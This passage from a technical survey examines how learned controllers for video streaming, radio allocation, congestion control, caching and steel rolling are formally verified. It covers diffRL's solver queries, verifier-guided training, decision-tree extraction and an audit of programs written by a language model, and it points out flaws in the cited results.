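For robustness, every component of s may lie anywhere between −ε and ε, and f(y, z) = |y − z|. For monotonicity, only one component may change, by between 0 and ε. If the action should rise with that input, then f(y, z) = y − z, which measures how far the action drops. (The paper's general definition prints this subtraction the other way round, which would limit rises instead of drops. Its Aurora case has it the right way.)

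Existing verifiers cannot handle this specification directly. They work best when the question concerns a known output neuron, but here the winning neuron depends on x, which can take any value in the range. diffRL avoids this problem by comparing two copies of the network one pair of actions at a time, as outlined in the previous section.

One copy receives x and the other receives x + s, so the limits on s restrict how their inputs can differ. diffRL writes one query for each pair of actions (i, j) that would break the specification. A solution to the query is an x and a permitted s for which action i has the highest score in the first copy and action j has the highest score in the second. Any solution is a counterexample. The specification fails exactly when some forbidden pair can occur, so if no query has a solution, the specification holds for the whole range.

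The number of queries depends only on the number of actions M and on the smallest forbidden change. Suppose a drop of d levels or more is forbidden. There are M − d ways to drop by exactly d levels, M − d − 1 ways to drop by d + 1, and so on down to a single way to drop from the top action to the bottom one. The total is

(M − d) + (M − d − 1) + … + 1 = (M − d)(M − d + 1)/2.

Robustness forbids the same jumps upwards as well, so it needs twice as many queries.

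| Controller | Actions M | d | Monotonicity queries | Robustness queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 6 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| CMARS, small | 15 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| CMARS, large | 30 | 16 | 105 | 210 |

CMARS is a controller that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. The counts of 6, 28 and 105 forbidden pairs match those Zangooei and colleagues report, but not the paper's formula. The formula allows a drop of "at most d", which includes a drop of exactly d, so it would forbid only 3, 21 and 91 pairs. Yet the six pairs listed for Pensieve include three drops of exactly three levels. In practice, then, diffRL allowed Pensieve to drop by at most two levels and CMARS by at most 7 or 15 units. An auditor who relied on the formula alone would misread the results, because one published counterexample for the small CMARS is a move from 9 units to 1, a drop of exactly 8, which the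 formula permits.

### Three ways to settle a query

diffRL can pass each query to any of three solvers, which represent the three main families of neural-network verifier. The autoscaler from the previous section is small enough to follow all three by hand. Take the original policy,

y = 10 + 40·ReLU(2x − 1) − 10·ReLU(x − e),

with the load x and the error rate e each between 0 and 0.4. The query asks whether a rise of 0.1 in load can ever remove more than 3 replicas. The correct answer is no. The overload unit stays inactive in both copies, since the load never exceeds 0.5, and the comparison unit removes at most 10 × 0.1 = 1 replica. Let r be the output of the comparison unit in the first copy and r′ its output in the second. The drop is 10(r′ − r), so a counterexample needs r′ − r to exceed 0.3.

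Marabou, the SMT solver that whiRL also used, first relaxes each ReLU. It requires r′ to be at least 0 and at least the unit's input, x + 0.1 − e, but does not yet require r′ to equal one of the two. The remaining constraints are linear and easy to solve. One solution is x = e = 0.2 with r = 0 and r′ = 0.4, which would mean a drop of 4 replicas. A real ReLU would give r′ = 0.1 there, so this solution is not a valid counterexample. Marabou tries to repair such mismatches, and when it cannot, it splits the problem into two cases. If the unit in the second copy is active, r′ equals x + 0.1 − e, which is at most 0.1 more than r. If it is inactive, r′ is 0 and there is no drop. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the query has no solution.

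The second family is mixed-integer programming, which Dethise and colleagues had used for Pensieve. The solver, Gurobi in diffRL's case, gives each undecided ReLU a switch b that must be 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. Before it starts, a quick calculation finds the range of each unit's input. The overload unit can never become active in this query, so it needs no switch. The input to the second comparison unit lies between −0.3 and 0.5, which gives two further constraints:

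r′ ≤ 0.5b and r′ ≤ (x + 0.1 − e) + 0.3(1 − b).

When b is 0 or 1, these constraints force r′ to take its true value. The solver first lets b take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The largest drop in this looser problem is 2.5 replicas, at b = 0.5. Since that is below 3, the solver doesn't have to try b = 0 and b = 1 separately. It would have to if the query were about a drop of more than 2.

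Branch and bound, the third family, computes limits on the output instead of searching for a solution. diffRL uses Alpha-Beta-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2023. With the crudest possible limits, the first copy requests at most 10 replicas anywhere in the range and the second at least 5. These limits allow a drop of 5, so they don't prove the property. The verifier then splits the range into smaller boxes and computes the limits for each one. Once it has divided both the load and the error rate into four, the worst of the 16 boxes allows a drop of exactly 3, which completes the proof. Alpha-Beta-CROWN computes much tighter limits, so it needs fewer boxes.

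For their queries, Zangooei and colleagues found it more effective to split the input ranges, as in the 16 boxes, than to split on whether a unit is active, the branch-and-bound method described in the previous section. They also extended the verifier to use the output conditions, namely that action i wins in one copy and action j in the other, to tighten its limits on the intermediate layers.

All three methods can return "unknown" when time runs out. diffRL allows 600 seconds per query. In the worst case, the 105 queries for one monotonicity property of the large CMARS would take a single solver 17.5 hours.

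### Pensieve: size, coverage and training

Zangooei and colleagues trained two versions of Pensieve that differed only in the width of their layers. The larger had 128 units in each block and about 103,000 parameters, and the smaller had 64 units and about 27,000. The architecture they describe implies 896 ReLUs in the larger network and 448 in the smaller, and every query contains two copies of the network. The two versions received almost the same reward throughout training, but when the team tried to verify that more throughput never leads to a much lower bitrate, about 45% fewer queries went unresolved for the smaller version.

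The paper's most practical finding is probably that the extra units made the controller much harder to verify without visibly improving its performance. An operator who wants a proof should therefore ask the developers for the smallest network that performs well enough before anyone tunes the verifier.

Combining solvers also helped. Marabou could not handle Pensieve, because the network processes its inputs in separate groups, but the team ran the other two solvers on every query. Only one of the two finished in time on about 60% of the resolved queries for the larger network and about 35% for the smaller one.

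The proofs become much harder to obtain as the input ranges widen. The team ran each check on the middle 60% of every input's range, then on wider portions up to the full range. The solvers settled most queries at 60% and 80%, but the share they could not settle grew considerably at 100%, especially for robustness.

A proof at "60% coverage" is less reassuring than it sounds. At this coverage, diffRL removes the lowest fifth and the highest fifth of every input's range. One of the specifications for Pensieve concerns what happens when the buffer is nearly empty, since a high bitrate is then most likely to interrupt the video. The proof excludes every state in which the buffer is in the lowest fifth of its range, including the states that motivated the specification.

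Zangooei and colleagues also checked copies of the networks saved at different points in training. The larger network violated the throughput specification more often early in training than later, but a few violations remained at the end. Some queries that a solver had proved safe for one copy were unsafe for a later one. Later copies could also be harder to verify, despite having the same architecture, because training had made the boundaries between bitrates more complicated. The number of units in a network is therefore only a rough guide to how long a proof will take.

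### CMARS: a large jump from a tiny change

CMARS reads 19 measurements, each scaled between 0 and 1, and chooses how many blocks of radio capacity to give one group of users. In the most striking counterexample, the version with 30 actions and two hidden layers allocates 3 blocks when there is little traffic, few devices and no recent breaches of service guarantees. It allocates 29 blocks when the inputs change by no more than 0.001.

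A difference of 0.001 in a reading is well within ordinary measurement error, so a group of users that needs almost nothing could receive nearly all the available capacity and lose it at the next reading. Zangooei and colleagues add that an attacker who could nudge the measurements might cause such jumps on purpose. They suspect that states like this one were rare in the training data.

The same network was one of the two best on the overall count, with few violations and many queries proved safe. The count measures how many forbidden pairs of actions are possible, and the pair (3, 29) is one of 210 entries. It does not account for the size of a jump or how often the network would be in a state where that jump is possible. An auditor should therefore read the worst counterexamples individually before relying on the percentage of safe queries.

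Adding a third hidden layer had mixed results. With 15 actions, the three-layer network violated its specifications much more often than the two-layer one, and the solvers left more of its queries unresolved. With 30 actions, both networks did well. All of these networks had only 32 units per layer, but the third layer changed which solver worked best. Mixed-integer programming settled every query on the two-layer networks but began to time out on the three-layer ones. On the three-layer network with 15 actions, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than mixed-integer programming. Alpha-Beta-CROWN finished every query on the three-layer network with 30 actions, where most answers were "safe", but tended to find fewer violations than Marabou elsewhere.

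### Aurora: safe in the middle, unsafe at the edges

Aurora's network outputs a single number instead of choosing from a list of actions. The controller draws its action from a normal distribution with that number as its mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. A positive action raises the sending rate and a negative one lowers it. diffRL therefore compares the two means directly, without using pairs.

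Zangooei and colleagues count it as a violation if the mean is at least 0.25 in one copy and at most −0.25 in the other. At exactly those values, each copy's draw has a probability of Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69 of falling on the same side of zero as its mean, so the chance that the first copy speeds up and the second slows down is Φ(0.5)². The paper reports this as about 40%, but its formula gives 48%. Smaller reversals don't count as violations. If the mean moves from 0.2 to −0.2, the specification holds, although a version of Aurora that used the mean instead of a draw would switch from speeding up to slowing down every time.

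The three specifications were that better packet delivery should not reverse an increase in rate, that lower latency should not do so either, and that small changes to all inputs together should not reverse the direction of any rate change. On 70% of each input's range, all three solvers proved all three specifications. On the full range, Marabou and Alpha-Beta-CROWN timed out on all three, while mixed-integer programming found a counterexample to each.

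Both sets of results are correct, and they are compatible. The network has nine inputs, so 70% of each input's range covers only about 4% of the volume of possible inputs (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). The middle of the ranges may well still contain most of the traffic that Aurora handles. But if diffRL restricts Aurora's ranges as it does Pensieve's, the excluded edges include latency close to its minimum and nearly perfect delivery, which are normal on an uncongested link. These are also close to the conditions in which whiRL found that its own version of Aurora slowed down for no reason, though the two teams checked separately trained networks, so neither result confirms the other.

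The Aurora results also show why a timeout doesn't settle whether a property holds. An auditor with only Marabou or only Alpha-Beta-CROWN would have had three proofs on the smaller range and three timeouts on the full range. There was a violation in each case that timed out, and an auditor who read the timeouts as "nothing found" would have missed all three.

### What a one-step proof covers

Each proof in diffRL concerns a single decision. Because x can be any state in the range, the proof holds however the system reached that state, and no unrolling is needed. The proofs do not establish that the controller performs well.

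A controller that ignores its inputs and always chooses the lowest bitrate is perfectly robust and monotonic. It would pass every check that diffRL ran on Pensieve, as Zangooei and colleagues acknowledge, but its users would get blurred video on a fast connection. It would fail an older, simpler specification from whiRL, which requires that the controller not stream a whole video at the lowest bitrate when the connection is excellent. An auditor needs some specifications for robustness and monotonicity, and some that rule out poor performance of this kind.

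A robustness specification also needs a tolerance. If a controller chooses from a finite list of actions and doesn't always choose the same one, two almost identical inputs on either side of some boundary get different actions. Only a constant controller could satisfy a specification that allowed no change, so the specification has to allow at least a move to the next level.

Pensieve's queries cover rises in throughput of up to 0.01 and permit drops of up to two levels, but the specification does not prevent these drops from accumulating. A policy could drop two levels, then two more after throughput rises by just over 0.01, and one more after another such rise. It would then have gone from the highest bitrate to the lowest while throughput improved by little more than 0.02. For monotonicity, a straightforward remedy is to forbid every drop. The proof would then cover rises of any size,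 because a large rise can be divided into small ones, none of which allows a drop. For Pensieve this takes 15 queries instead of 6, and more of them would presumably fail.

Some counterexamples may describe states that cannot occur. Pensieve takes recent throughput and recent download times as inputs, which are related because a faster connection shortens the download. Most verifiers cannot express this relationship because it is nonlinear. Eliyahu and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing one of the two quantities in their queries. diffRL's throughput specification instead raises the throughput and leaves the download times unchanged, so a solver may return a pair of readings that no video player would report. This does not invalidate a proof, which just covers more states than necessary. But before retraining a controller because of a counterexample, an engineer should check that its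 values could occur together.

The proof also applies only to the network as encoded for the solver. Besides Pensieve, Dethise and colleagues analysed RL-Cache, which decides what a content-delivery server should store. RL-Cache uses a smooth activation function, which they replaced with straight-line segments in the encoding. They acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee, because the proof then covers only an approximation of RL-Cache, but they found that the difference was generally negligible in practice.

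Any retraining voids the proof, as the saved copies of Pensieve show. This need not be a serious burden, because the specification doesn't change and a team can rerun the same queries on new weights, as programmers rerun their tests. Eliyahu and colleagues reran their queries during Aurora's training. The specifications that the final version satisfied already held after the first of seven training episodes, and the ones it failed had never held. More of the same training was evidently not going to fix those failures, so the reward or the training data had to change.

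### Training with a verifier in the loop

A yes-or-no verdict on a finished controller is little help in repairing it if it fails. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) instead makes the verifier part of training, in a system later renamed Canopy. The paper applies this system to Orca, a learned controller that works on top of Cubic, a standard hand-written method for congestion control. Cubic calculates a window, the amount of data that may be in transit at once. Orca's neural network periodically outputs a number *a* between −1 and 1, and Orca multiplies the window by 2²ᵃ, so it can cut the window to as little as a quarter or enlarge it up to fourfold.

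Orca has the weaknesses the proofs above suggest. When the researchers added up to 5% random noise to its delay readings, Orca left much of the link unused. In a separate test without noise, delays were low and Cubic proposed a window of more than 100, but Orca kept reducing it to below 50.

C3 trains the controller on two kinds of specification. Under the performance specification, the window must not grow if the queueing delay has stayed in the top quarter of its scale for several steps, and must not shrink if the delay has stayed in the bottom quarter. Under the robustness specification, a 5% error in the delay reading must not change the window by more than 1%.

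At each training step, the verifier takes a range of delays and computes an interval guaranteed to contain every resulting change in the window. It uses the same crude arithmetic as for the autoscaler's 16 boxes, and C3 likewise splits the range to tighten the interval, using five pieces during training. The controller receives a reward equal to the share of the interval that the specification allows. If the window must not grow and the interval runs from −6 to +2, three quarters of it is acceptable and the reward is 0.75. In the main experiments, this reward counted for a quarter of the total and Orca's usual reward for the rest.

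A partial score gives the training procedure something to improve, whereas a pass-or-fail result would nearly always be a fail. However, an interval entirely outside the permitted region scores 0 however far outside it lies, so in the worst cases the score doesn't indicate which way to adjust the controller.

The trained controllers came closer to their specifications than Orca but did not satisfy them everywhere. In test runs over 22 recorded or artificial bandwidth patterns, the verifier split the range of delays into 50 pieces at every step and counted a step as fully certified only if all 50 passed. C3 was fully certified on 50% to 66% of steps for the high-delay part of the performance specification and on 62% to 71% for the low-delay part. Orca's shares ranged from half of C3's to less than a sixth. For robustness, C3 was fully certified on 44% to 70% of steps and Orca on less than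 5%.

Yang and colleagues overstate their result when they call it "worst-case reliability" in the abstract. They later say that training only nudges the controller towards a full proof and is not guaranteed to reach one. In the performance tests, the verifier could not certify the decision on a third to a half of the steps. Some of those decisions may have been fine, because the computed interval is usually wider than the true range of outputs, but the certificate does not show which ones.

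Each C3 certificate also covers a smaller part of the input space than a symbolic property in diffRL. C3 lets the delay vary but holds throughput, loss and the other readings at the values it has just observed. A certified step is therefore proved only for inputs near one moment of one test run, and a slightly different loss rate would need a new certificate.

C3 seems more convincing as a training method than as a source of guarantees. With the performance specification, its 95th-percentile delay was 7% to 38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29% to 78% lower on links with large ones, with about the same link utilization. The controller evidently learned something useful from the specification that Orca's reward had left out. An auditor would still have to run a verifier, such as those in diffRL, on the finished network to get a guarantee for a stated range of inputs.

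## Controllers in readable form: decision trees and generated programs

C3's training brings a neural network closer to its specification but makes it no easier to read. Another approach is to express the controller's decisions in a form that an engineer can read and a solver can handle quickly. Engineers can train a decision tree to copy a neural network, or skip the network and have a language model write a short program.

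### Copying a network into a tree

A decision tree fitted only to recordings of a network's decisions tends to fail as a copy of the network. The tree's small mistakes can take the system into states that the network never reached, and the recordings contain no examples for those states. An older algorithm called DAgger solves this by putting the tree in control and recording what the network would have done in every state the tree reaches.

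DAgger treats all mistakes as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on it with an algorithm called VIPER, which works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record each state together with the action the network chose.
2. Give every recorded state s the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over all actions a.
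3. Draw a new training set from the records, picking states in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit a decision tree to that set with CART, a standard tree-fitting method.
5. Run the new tree, label each state it reaches with the network's action, add these to the records and return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that did best in validation.

Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the controller takes action a in state s and follows the network from then on. V(s) is the total if it follows the network immediately. The weight is the reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. Suppose a video player's buffer is nearly empty, and the totals are 50 for the network's choice and 10 for the worst bitrate, for a weight of 40. With a half-full buffer, the totals might be 50 and 48, for a weight of 2. The first state then appears 20 times as often in the training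 set, so the tree uses more of its branches on states where a bad choice loses more reward.

Bastani and colleagues also construct an example in which the policy that agrees with the network more often is the worse one. It disagrees on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, yet it earns no reward. The other policy disagrees on a large share of steps but earns almost the full reward. A tree that matches the network 99% of the time can therefore still be a bad controller if the other 1% contains the decisions that matter.

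For a version of the algorithm that fits simpler models, they prove that

J(copy) ≤ J(network) + T·ε + Õ(1),

where J is the cost of a run (its total reward with the sign reversed), T is the number of steps, ε is the weighted training error, and the last term is a remainder that hardly grows with T. The proof needs a convex training problem, which fitting a tree is not, so VIPER itself is a heuristic. Even where the bound holds, it limits the expected cost of a run. It doesn't establish that a specification holds in every state.

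VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and got perfect scores on three small control problems, including the video game Pong with object positions as inputs instead of pixels. They were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. Bastani and colleagues then verified the trees. In a simplified Pong, they tried to prove that a falling ball always comes back up within 40 steps, but the solver found a case in which the tree misses the ball. They fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer, so the proof that the tree never loses applies to a slightly easier game. An operator usually can't make the equivalent change to a production network.

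Later work found several weaknesses in the approach. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the extracted policy performs poorly if a tree cannot approximate the network well. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are larger than they need to be for their performance. Training is also slow, with nearly all of the time spent on the network. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), VIPER took up to 8 hours, while a method that optimises the tree itself usually finished within 2.

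### Metis and Trustee

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies VIPER's method to network controllers in a system called Metis. Metis collects and reweights the network's decisions as VIPER does, then prunes the tree by removing branches that add too little accuracy for their size. Pensieve's tree could have up to 1,000 leaves before pruning. With 200 leaves, it scored less than 0.6% below the original network on video quality. The tree for AuTO, a neural network that schedules traffic in data centres, performed within 2% of the original. Converting a trained network into a tree took less than 40 seconds.

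These trees were good enough to replace the networks, and they caused far less delay. AuTO's network took 62 milliseconds on average to make a decision, and many short transfers in a data centre end sooner than that. The tree was about 27 times faster. On a 1.2 megabit-per-second connection, Pensieve's network added more than 9 seconds to a web page's loading time, while the tree added 0.06 seconds.

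The tree also inherited one of Pensieve's faults. On a steady link of 3 megabits per second, the best policy is to choose 2.85 megabits every time. Pensieve chose it in only 0.4% of its decisions and otherwise switched between 1.85 and 4.3 megabits, and the tree did the same. Meng and colleagues then raised the share of the bitrates that Pensieve rarely chose to about 1% of the tree's training data. The resulting tree scored about 1% higher than the original network on average. Repairing the network would have meant changing its reward and retraining it for hours or days, and the fault might have remained.

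*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more general tool called Trustee. VIPER and Metis need a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but Trustee works on any model that returns an answer for each input, including classifiers such as those that detect attacks. It selects trees by fidelity (how closely they match the model's answers) rather than by reward.

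In its suggested settings, Trustee fits a tree to a random 30% of the data, adds the cases the tree got wrong, and repeats this 50 times. It keeps the most faithful tree and cuts it down to the ten branches that handle the most cases. Because a single run can be misleading, it then repeats the whole process nine more times and returns the tree that agrees best with the others. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times on one classifier without this last step, a few of the trees agreed with the rest on only about 80% of cases.

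Fidelity was 0.99 or 1.00 in all seven case studies, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. For Pensieve, one of the seven, the tree scored 0.99, apparently compared with 0.90 for the tree from Metis.

### When a proof about the tree covers the network

If the operator deploys the tree, anything proved about the tree holds for the controller. Deploying the tree is practical with Metis, because its trees perform nearly as well as the networks. If the operator keeps the network and uses the tree only as an explanation, the proof does not apply to the network unless someone has also bounded the difference between the two in every state.

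With such a limit, the calculation is short. Suppose the network π and the tree τ never differ by more than δ anywhere in the stated range, and a permitted change s never moves the tree's action by more than d. Then

|π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ |π(x) − τ(x)| + |τ(x) − τ(x + s)| + |τ(x + s) − π(x + s)| ≤ d + 2δ.

The network therefore satisfies the same robustness specification with a looser tolerance. For Pensieve, diffRL's specification in practice allowed a change of at most two bitrate levels. If the tree is one level off in some states, 2δ is already 2, which leaves d = 0. The tree could then never change its choice in response to a small change, so it would have to be constant. A tree will nearly always be at least one level off somewhere, because its boundaries between bitrates run parallel to the axes while the network's can run in any direction, so the two disagree in thin strips between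 their boundaries.

Finding δ also requires proofs about the network, the kind of work the tree was supposed to avoid. Each leaf of the tree is a box of states with one fixed action, so a verifier would have to show for every box that the network stays within δ of that action. A 200-leaf tree requires 200 such proofs.

High fidelity on test data does not bound the disagreement between a tree and the network it approximates. A controller that acts once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, so a tree that agrees with the network 99% of the time still differs on about 14 of them. That estimate assumes conditions like those in the test data. Under other conditions, the tree can misrepresent the network altogether, as happened in one of Jacobs and colleagues' case studies.

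The neural network in that study reads the first 784 bytes of a session and decides whether the traffic comes from a virtual private network (VPN). Trustee reproduced all its decisions on the test data with a tree of only three comparisons, on bytes 43, 47 and 49. Three comparisons were enough because the data was flawed. Recordings of ordinary traffic began with a type of header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte position had a different meaning in each group.

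Jacobs and colleagues then overwrote these three bytes in the VPN samples with values typical of ordinary traffic. If the network had followed the tree's logic, it would have misclassified every VPN sample, but its accuracy did not change, evidently because it could also rely on other header bytes. Its accuracy fell to about chance only when they altered the first 128 bytes. Despite the tree's perfect fidelity, a correct proof that three bytes determine the tree's classification would not have held for the network.

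A second case in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Trustee's short tree identified Heartbleed, an attack on web servers, only by the large size of the server's largest reply. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with similarly large replies but different timing. The tree's rule should still have caught them, but the original classifier missed every one.

The VPN tree was still useful because it led the researchers to a real defect in the data. Such trees are good at suggesting what to test on the original model. REGUARD, a recent system by Hè and colleagues, instead distils readable rules for a guard that acts alongside the network. An auditor can examine what those rules do without needing them to describe the network.

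### Programs written by a language model

If the controller is a readable program from the start, auditors don't need a readable copy, which could behave differently from the original. PolicySmith generates controllers of this kind, as did the search that produced Google's Borg rule. For caching, Dwivedula and colleagues kept everything fixed except one function, which gives each stored object a score. When the cache is full, it deletes the object with the lowest score. The function can use the object's size, number of accesses and last access time, along with statistics about the rest of the cache and a list of recent deletions.

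The eight search runs for caching cost about $7 in total in fees for the language model, GPT-4o mini. With such a narrow task, 92% of the generated functions compiled at the first attempt. The best rule for each collection of recordings came second, on average over that collection, to an established method, GDSF.

The published example is about 20 lines long, and reading it is enough to prove, without a solver, that another access never lowers an object's score if all other inputs are fixed. The score starts with 20 points per access. The program adds 50 points if the object has more accesses than about 70% of the cache and subtracts 5 otherwise, and it subtracts 15 if the object has fewer than three accesses. None of these terms falls as the number of accesses rises.

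Reading the same program also reveals what looks like a mistake. One line, which Dwivedula and colleagues describe as a penalty for old objects, subtracts 30 points if the time of the last access is below the 75th percentile of ages in the cache. This compares a point in time with a duration, which makes little sense unless the simulator stores ages in an unusual way. Once the clock has run for longer than a typical object stays in the cache, the condition would probably never be true again. The search would not have exposed the problem, because the program still scored well on its recording.

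### What the Linux kernel accepts

Congestion control is harder because it runs inside the Linux kernel, where a fault can crash the whole machine. PolicySmith places the generated code in an eBPF program, a small program that Linux can load into the running kernel. The kernel's built-in verifier checks every such program before loading it and rejects any that fail. The generated code only calculates the new limit on data in transit, and a hand-written kernel module does the rest.

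A generated program that runs in the kernel may not use floating-point arithmetic, unbounded loops or locks, and it must guard against division by zero. Of 100 candidates, 63 passed the verifier at the first attempt, and another 19 passed after the language model received the error messages. Most failures came from floating-point numbers and unguarded divisions.

The kernel's verifier checks that a program is safe to run, not that it controls traffic well. On a test link, the programs that passed used from 23% to 98% of the capacity and added average queueing delays of 2 to 40 milliseconds. A program that always allowed only one packet in transit could also pass. An auditor who wants assurance about the traffic has to write separate specifications for it.

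### An audit of 174 generated programs

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) does this for programs that control a steel mill. The paper describes the audit in unusual detail, and although steel rolling is very different from networking, the method would work for any short program that turns readings into settings.

The mill rolls a hot slab thinner, typically from 100 millimetres to 10, in at most 25 passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much to reduce the thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the controllers in Python and revised them after seeing their results on eight simulated jobs. The best program scored 55.5 on these jobs, compared with 41.0 for a simple controller the researchers wrote by hand.

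Siboni and colleagues audited 174 of the programs in five layers:

1. Twenty-nine checks on the source code, made without running it, look for faults such as forbidden imports, unguarded divisions and missing return values.
2. Interval analysis tracks the range of every quantity through the program's arithmetic. If the slab is 5 to 110 millimetres thick and the target is 5 to 15, for example, the remaining reduction lies between −10 and 105.
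3. A catalogue of 11 specifications states what a controller of this mill must or should do.
4. Z3, an SMT solver, tries to prove the specifications for all inputs in the stated ranges. For monotonicity it compares two copies of the program, much as diffRL does with two copies of a network.
5. Tests run the program on 200 random inputs and 7 chosen edge cases, and cover whatever Z3 could not settle.

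The table gives the number of programs with each result.

| Specification | Proved | Counterexample | Left to testing | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never rolls thinner than the target | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never exceeds the mill's limit per pass | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never requests a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thicker slab, larger reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Smaller grain in the steel, longer wait | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
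| Higher force, lower speed | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| Reduction responds to thickness | 0 | 0 | 174 | 0 |
| Wait responds to temperature or grain | 0 | 0 | 174 | 26 |
| Speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |
| Small change of input, no sudden jump | 0 | 0 | 174 | 2 |

There is no Z3 result for the eleventh specification, that the same input always gives the same output, but no program failed it in testing. The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program and never more than 0.24, so all 174 programs together took less than a minute of computing time. The time limit in diffRL is 600 seconds for a single query.

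The three safety proofs are weaker than they sound. Along with the readings, each program receives a mask, a list of the reductions allowed at that moment. The mask already excludes any reduction that would go below the target or above the mill's limit. Z3 proves the three properties by showing that every reduction on the mask satisfies them, without analyzing how the program picks one, so it is unsurprising that all 174 passed. The safety comes mainly from the mask, which the simulator enforces whatever the program requests. The audit tests whether a program's own requests stay within the mask, but does not prove that they do.

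The specifications also cover only the controller's requests, not their effects on the mill. On a wider set of 81 simulated jobs, the best program exceeded the force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 times for the hand-written controller. An engineer who read only "all safety properties proved" would not expect this difference.

Much of the speed comes from leaving the difficult questions to testing. Z3 cannot analyze a program that searches through the mask or calls helper functions, so it could not check any of the 174 programs against the rule about thicker slabs. The audit report for the best program lists the Z3 layer as 10 checks passed out of 10, but Z3 proved only three of them and deferred the other seven. An auditor should ask for the number proved and the number deferred separately.

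As the previous section noted, a controller that ignores its inputs satisfies every monotonicity rule. The responsiveness tests help identify such controllers. On the test inputs, 92 of the 174 programs never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature. Some of the 45 proofs that higher force never raises the speed may well be about programs whose speed never changes.

### A program that passes and then stalls

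The best program had no errors in its audit and completed all eight jobs used in the search. Siboni and colleagues then tried it on 42 jobs outside the usual range, and it failed to finish 5 of them, while the hand-written controller failed on 2.

In one of these jobs, the program had to roll a 100-millimetre slab down to 2 millimetres. It reached 5.400015 millimetres, which left 3.400015 to remove. The mask works in steps of 0.1 millimetres, so the largest reduction it allowed was 3.4. The program makes its final pass only if the mask allows the entire remaining reduction, and it missed this condition by 0.000015 millimetres. It therefore used its ordinary rule, which at this stage removes about 9.5% of the thickness, or 0.5 millimetres. But the simulated mill ignores any reduction below 1 millimetre, so the thickness stayed the same. The program then received the same readings and made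 the same request until the job ran out of passes.

None of the 11 specifications rules out a controller that does nothing, because such a controller never rolls the slab too thin. Siboni and colleagues propose an additional specification that if at least 1 millimetre remains and the mask allows a pass of 1 millimetre, the program must request at least that much. An audit needs both safety specifications, which state what must never happen, and progress specifications, which state what must eventually happen. For an autoscaler, the progress specification would be that a sustained overload must lead to more replicas within a few minutes.

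A target of 2 millimetres is also below the range that Z3 covered, which starts at 5 millimetres, but the audit missed the same weakness inside that range. With a target of 5 millimetres, the program requests a 2.0-millimetre pass for a slab 7.00 millimetres thick, but only a 0.7-millimetre pass for one 7.05 millimetres thick. This breaks the rule that a thicker slab gets a larger reduction, and none of the 207 test inputs exposed it. Since 0.7 is below the 1-millimetre threshold, a slab that arrived at 7.05 millimetres would presumably get stuck there as well.

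Random tests might have missed the stall even with the right specification. The slow rule applies only if the steel's grain is at least as fine as the target, and its output is less than 1 millimetre only if the slab is thinner than about 10 millimetres. Fewer than one in a thousand inputs drawn evenly from the audit's ranges would meet both conditions.

Another defence is to simulate several programs before choosing one. Siboni and colleagues selected four complementary programs, simulated all four on each new job and kept the best result, which let them finish 41 of the 42 jobs. This requires a fast and accurate simulator when the job arrives, which a steel mill may have but the operator of a large network often lacks.

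### Faults in the audit tool

Running the audit on 174 programs also exposed five defects in the audit tool, which Siboni and colleagues fixed before publishing the results. Two of them caused false alarms. Unlike the real masks, some of the test masks the tool generated were one entry too short, and some allowed a waiting time or speed of zero, so 22 sound programs appeared to break the safety specifications or return settings outside their limits. Two other defects crashed parts of the tool on certain programs.

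The fifth defect was worse because it produced false proofs. When the tool reached a line it could not translate for Z3, it kept the variable's previous value. For the best program, Z3 therefore checked a controller that always requests a reduction of zero. Such a controller never reduces a thicker slab by less than a thinner one, so Z3 reported the rule about thicker slabs as proved. The actual program breaks that rule, as the example at 7.00 and 7.05 millimetres shows. The tool had reported the rule as proved for 63 programs and refuted for 45, but after the repair it could not prove or refute it for any of them.

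The tool's formula for the rule about grain and waiting time had a separate mistake. It compared a fixed expression with itself and did not include the program, so the proof succeeded for all 174 programs. The corrected formula gives the 98 in the table.

A false proof can go unnoticed indefinitely because nobody investigates a proof that succeeds, whereas investigating a false alarm usually reveals the mistake. A simple precaution is to test the tool on programs with known faults and confirm that it rejects them. For example, a controller that deliberately waits longer when the grain is coarser would have exposed the faulty formula immediately. When the repaired tool cannot translate a line, it marks the result as unknown and leaves the property to be checked by testing.

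### Reading and proving

Some of these faults are much easier to find by reading the program than by formal proof. Siboni and colleagues found a branch in the best program, labelled "conservative", that is supposed to split the end of the job into two gentle passes. It can never run because an earlier line handles every case that would reach it. This broke no specification, but an operator who trusted the comment would have expected the mill to behave differently. The odd comparison in the caching program is similar. A solver would report neither fault unless someone had first thought to write a specification that covered it.

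Reading a program is much less reliable for finding faults that depend on exact numbers. The line that causes the stall checks whether the remaining reduction is within the allowed maximum, which looks sensible. To see the problem, a reviewer would have to know that the mask rounds down to 0.1 millimetres and that the mill ignores small passes, neither of which appears in the program. A solver with an accurate model of the mask and a progress specification could find the case without a reviewer having to spot it.

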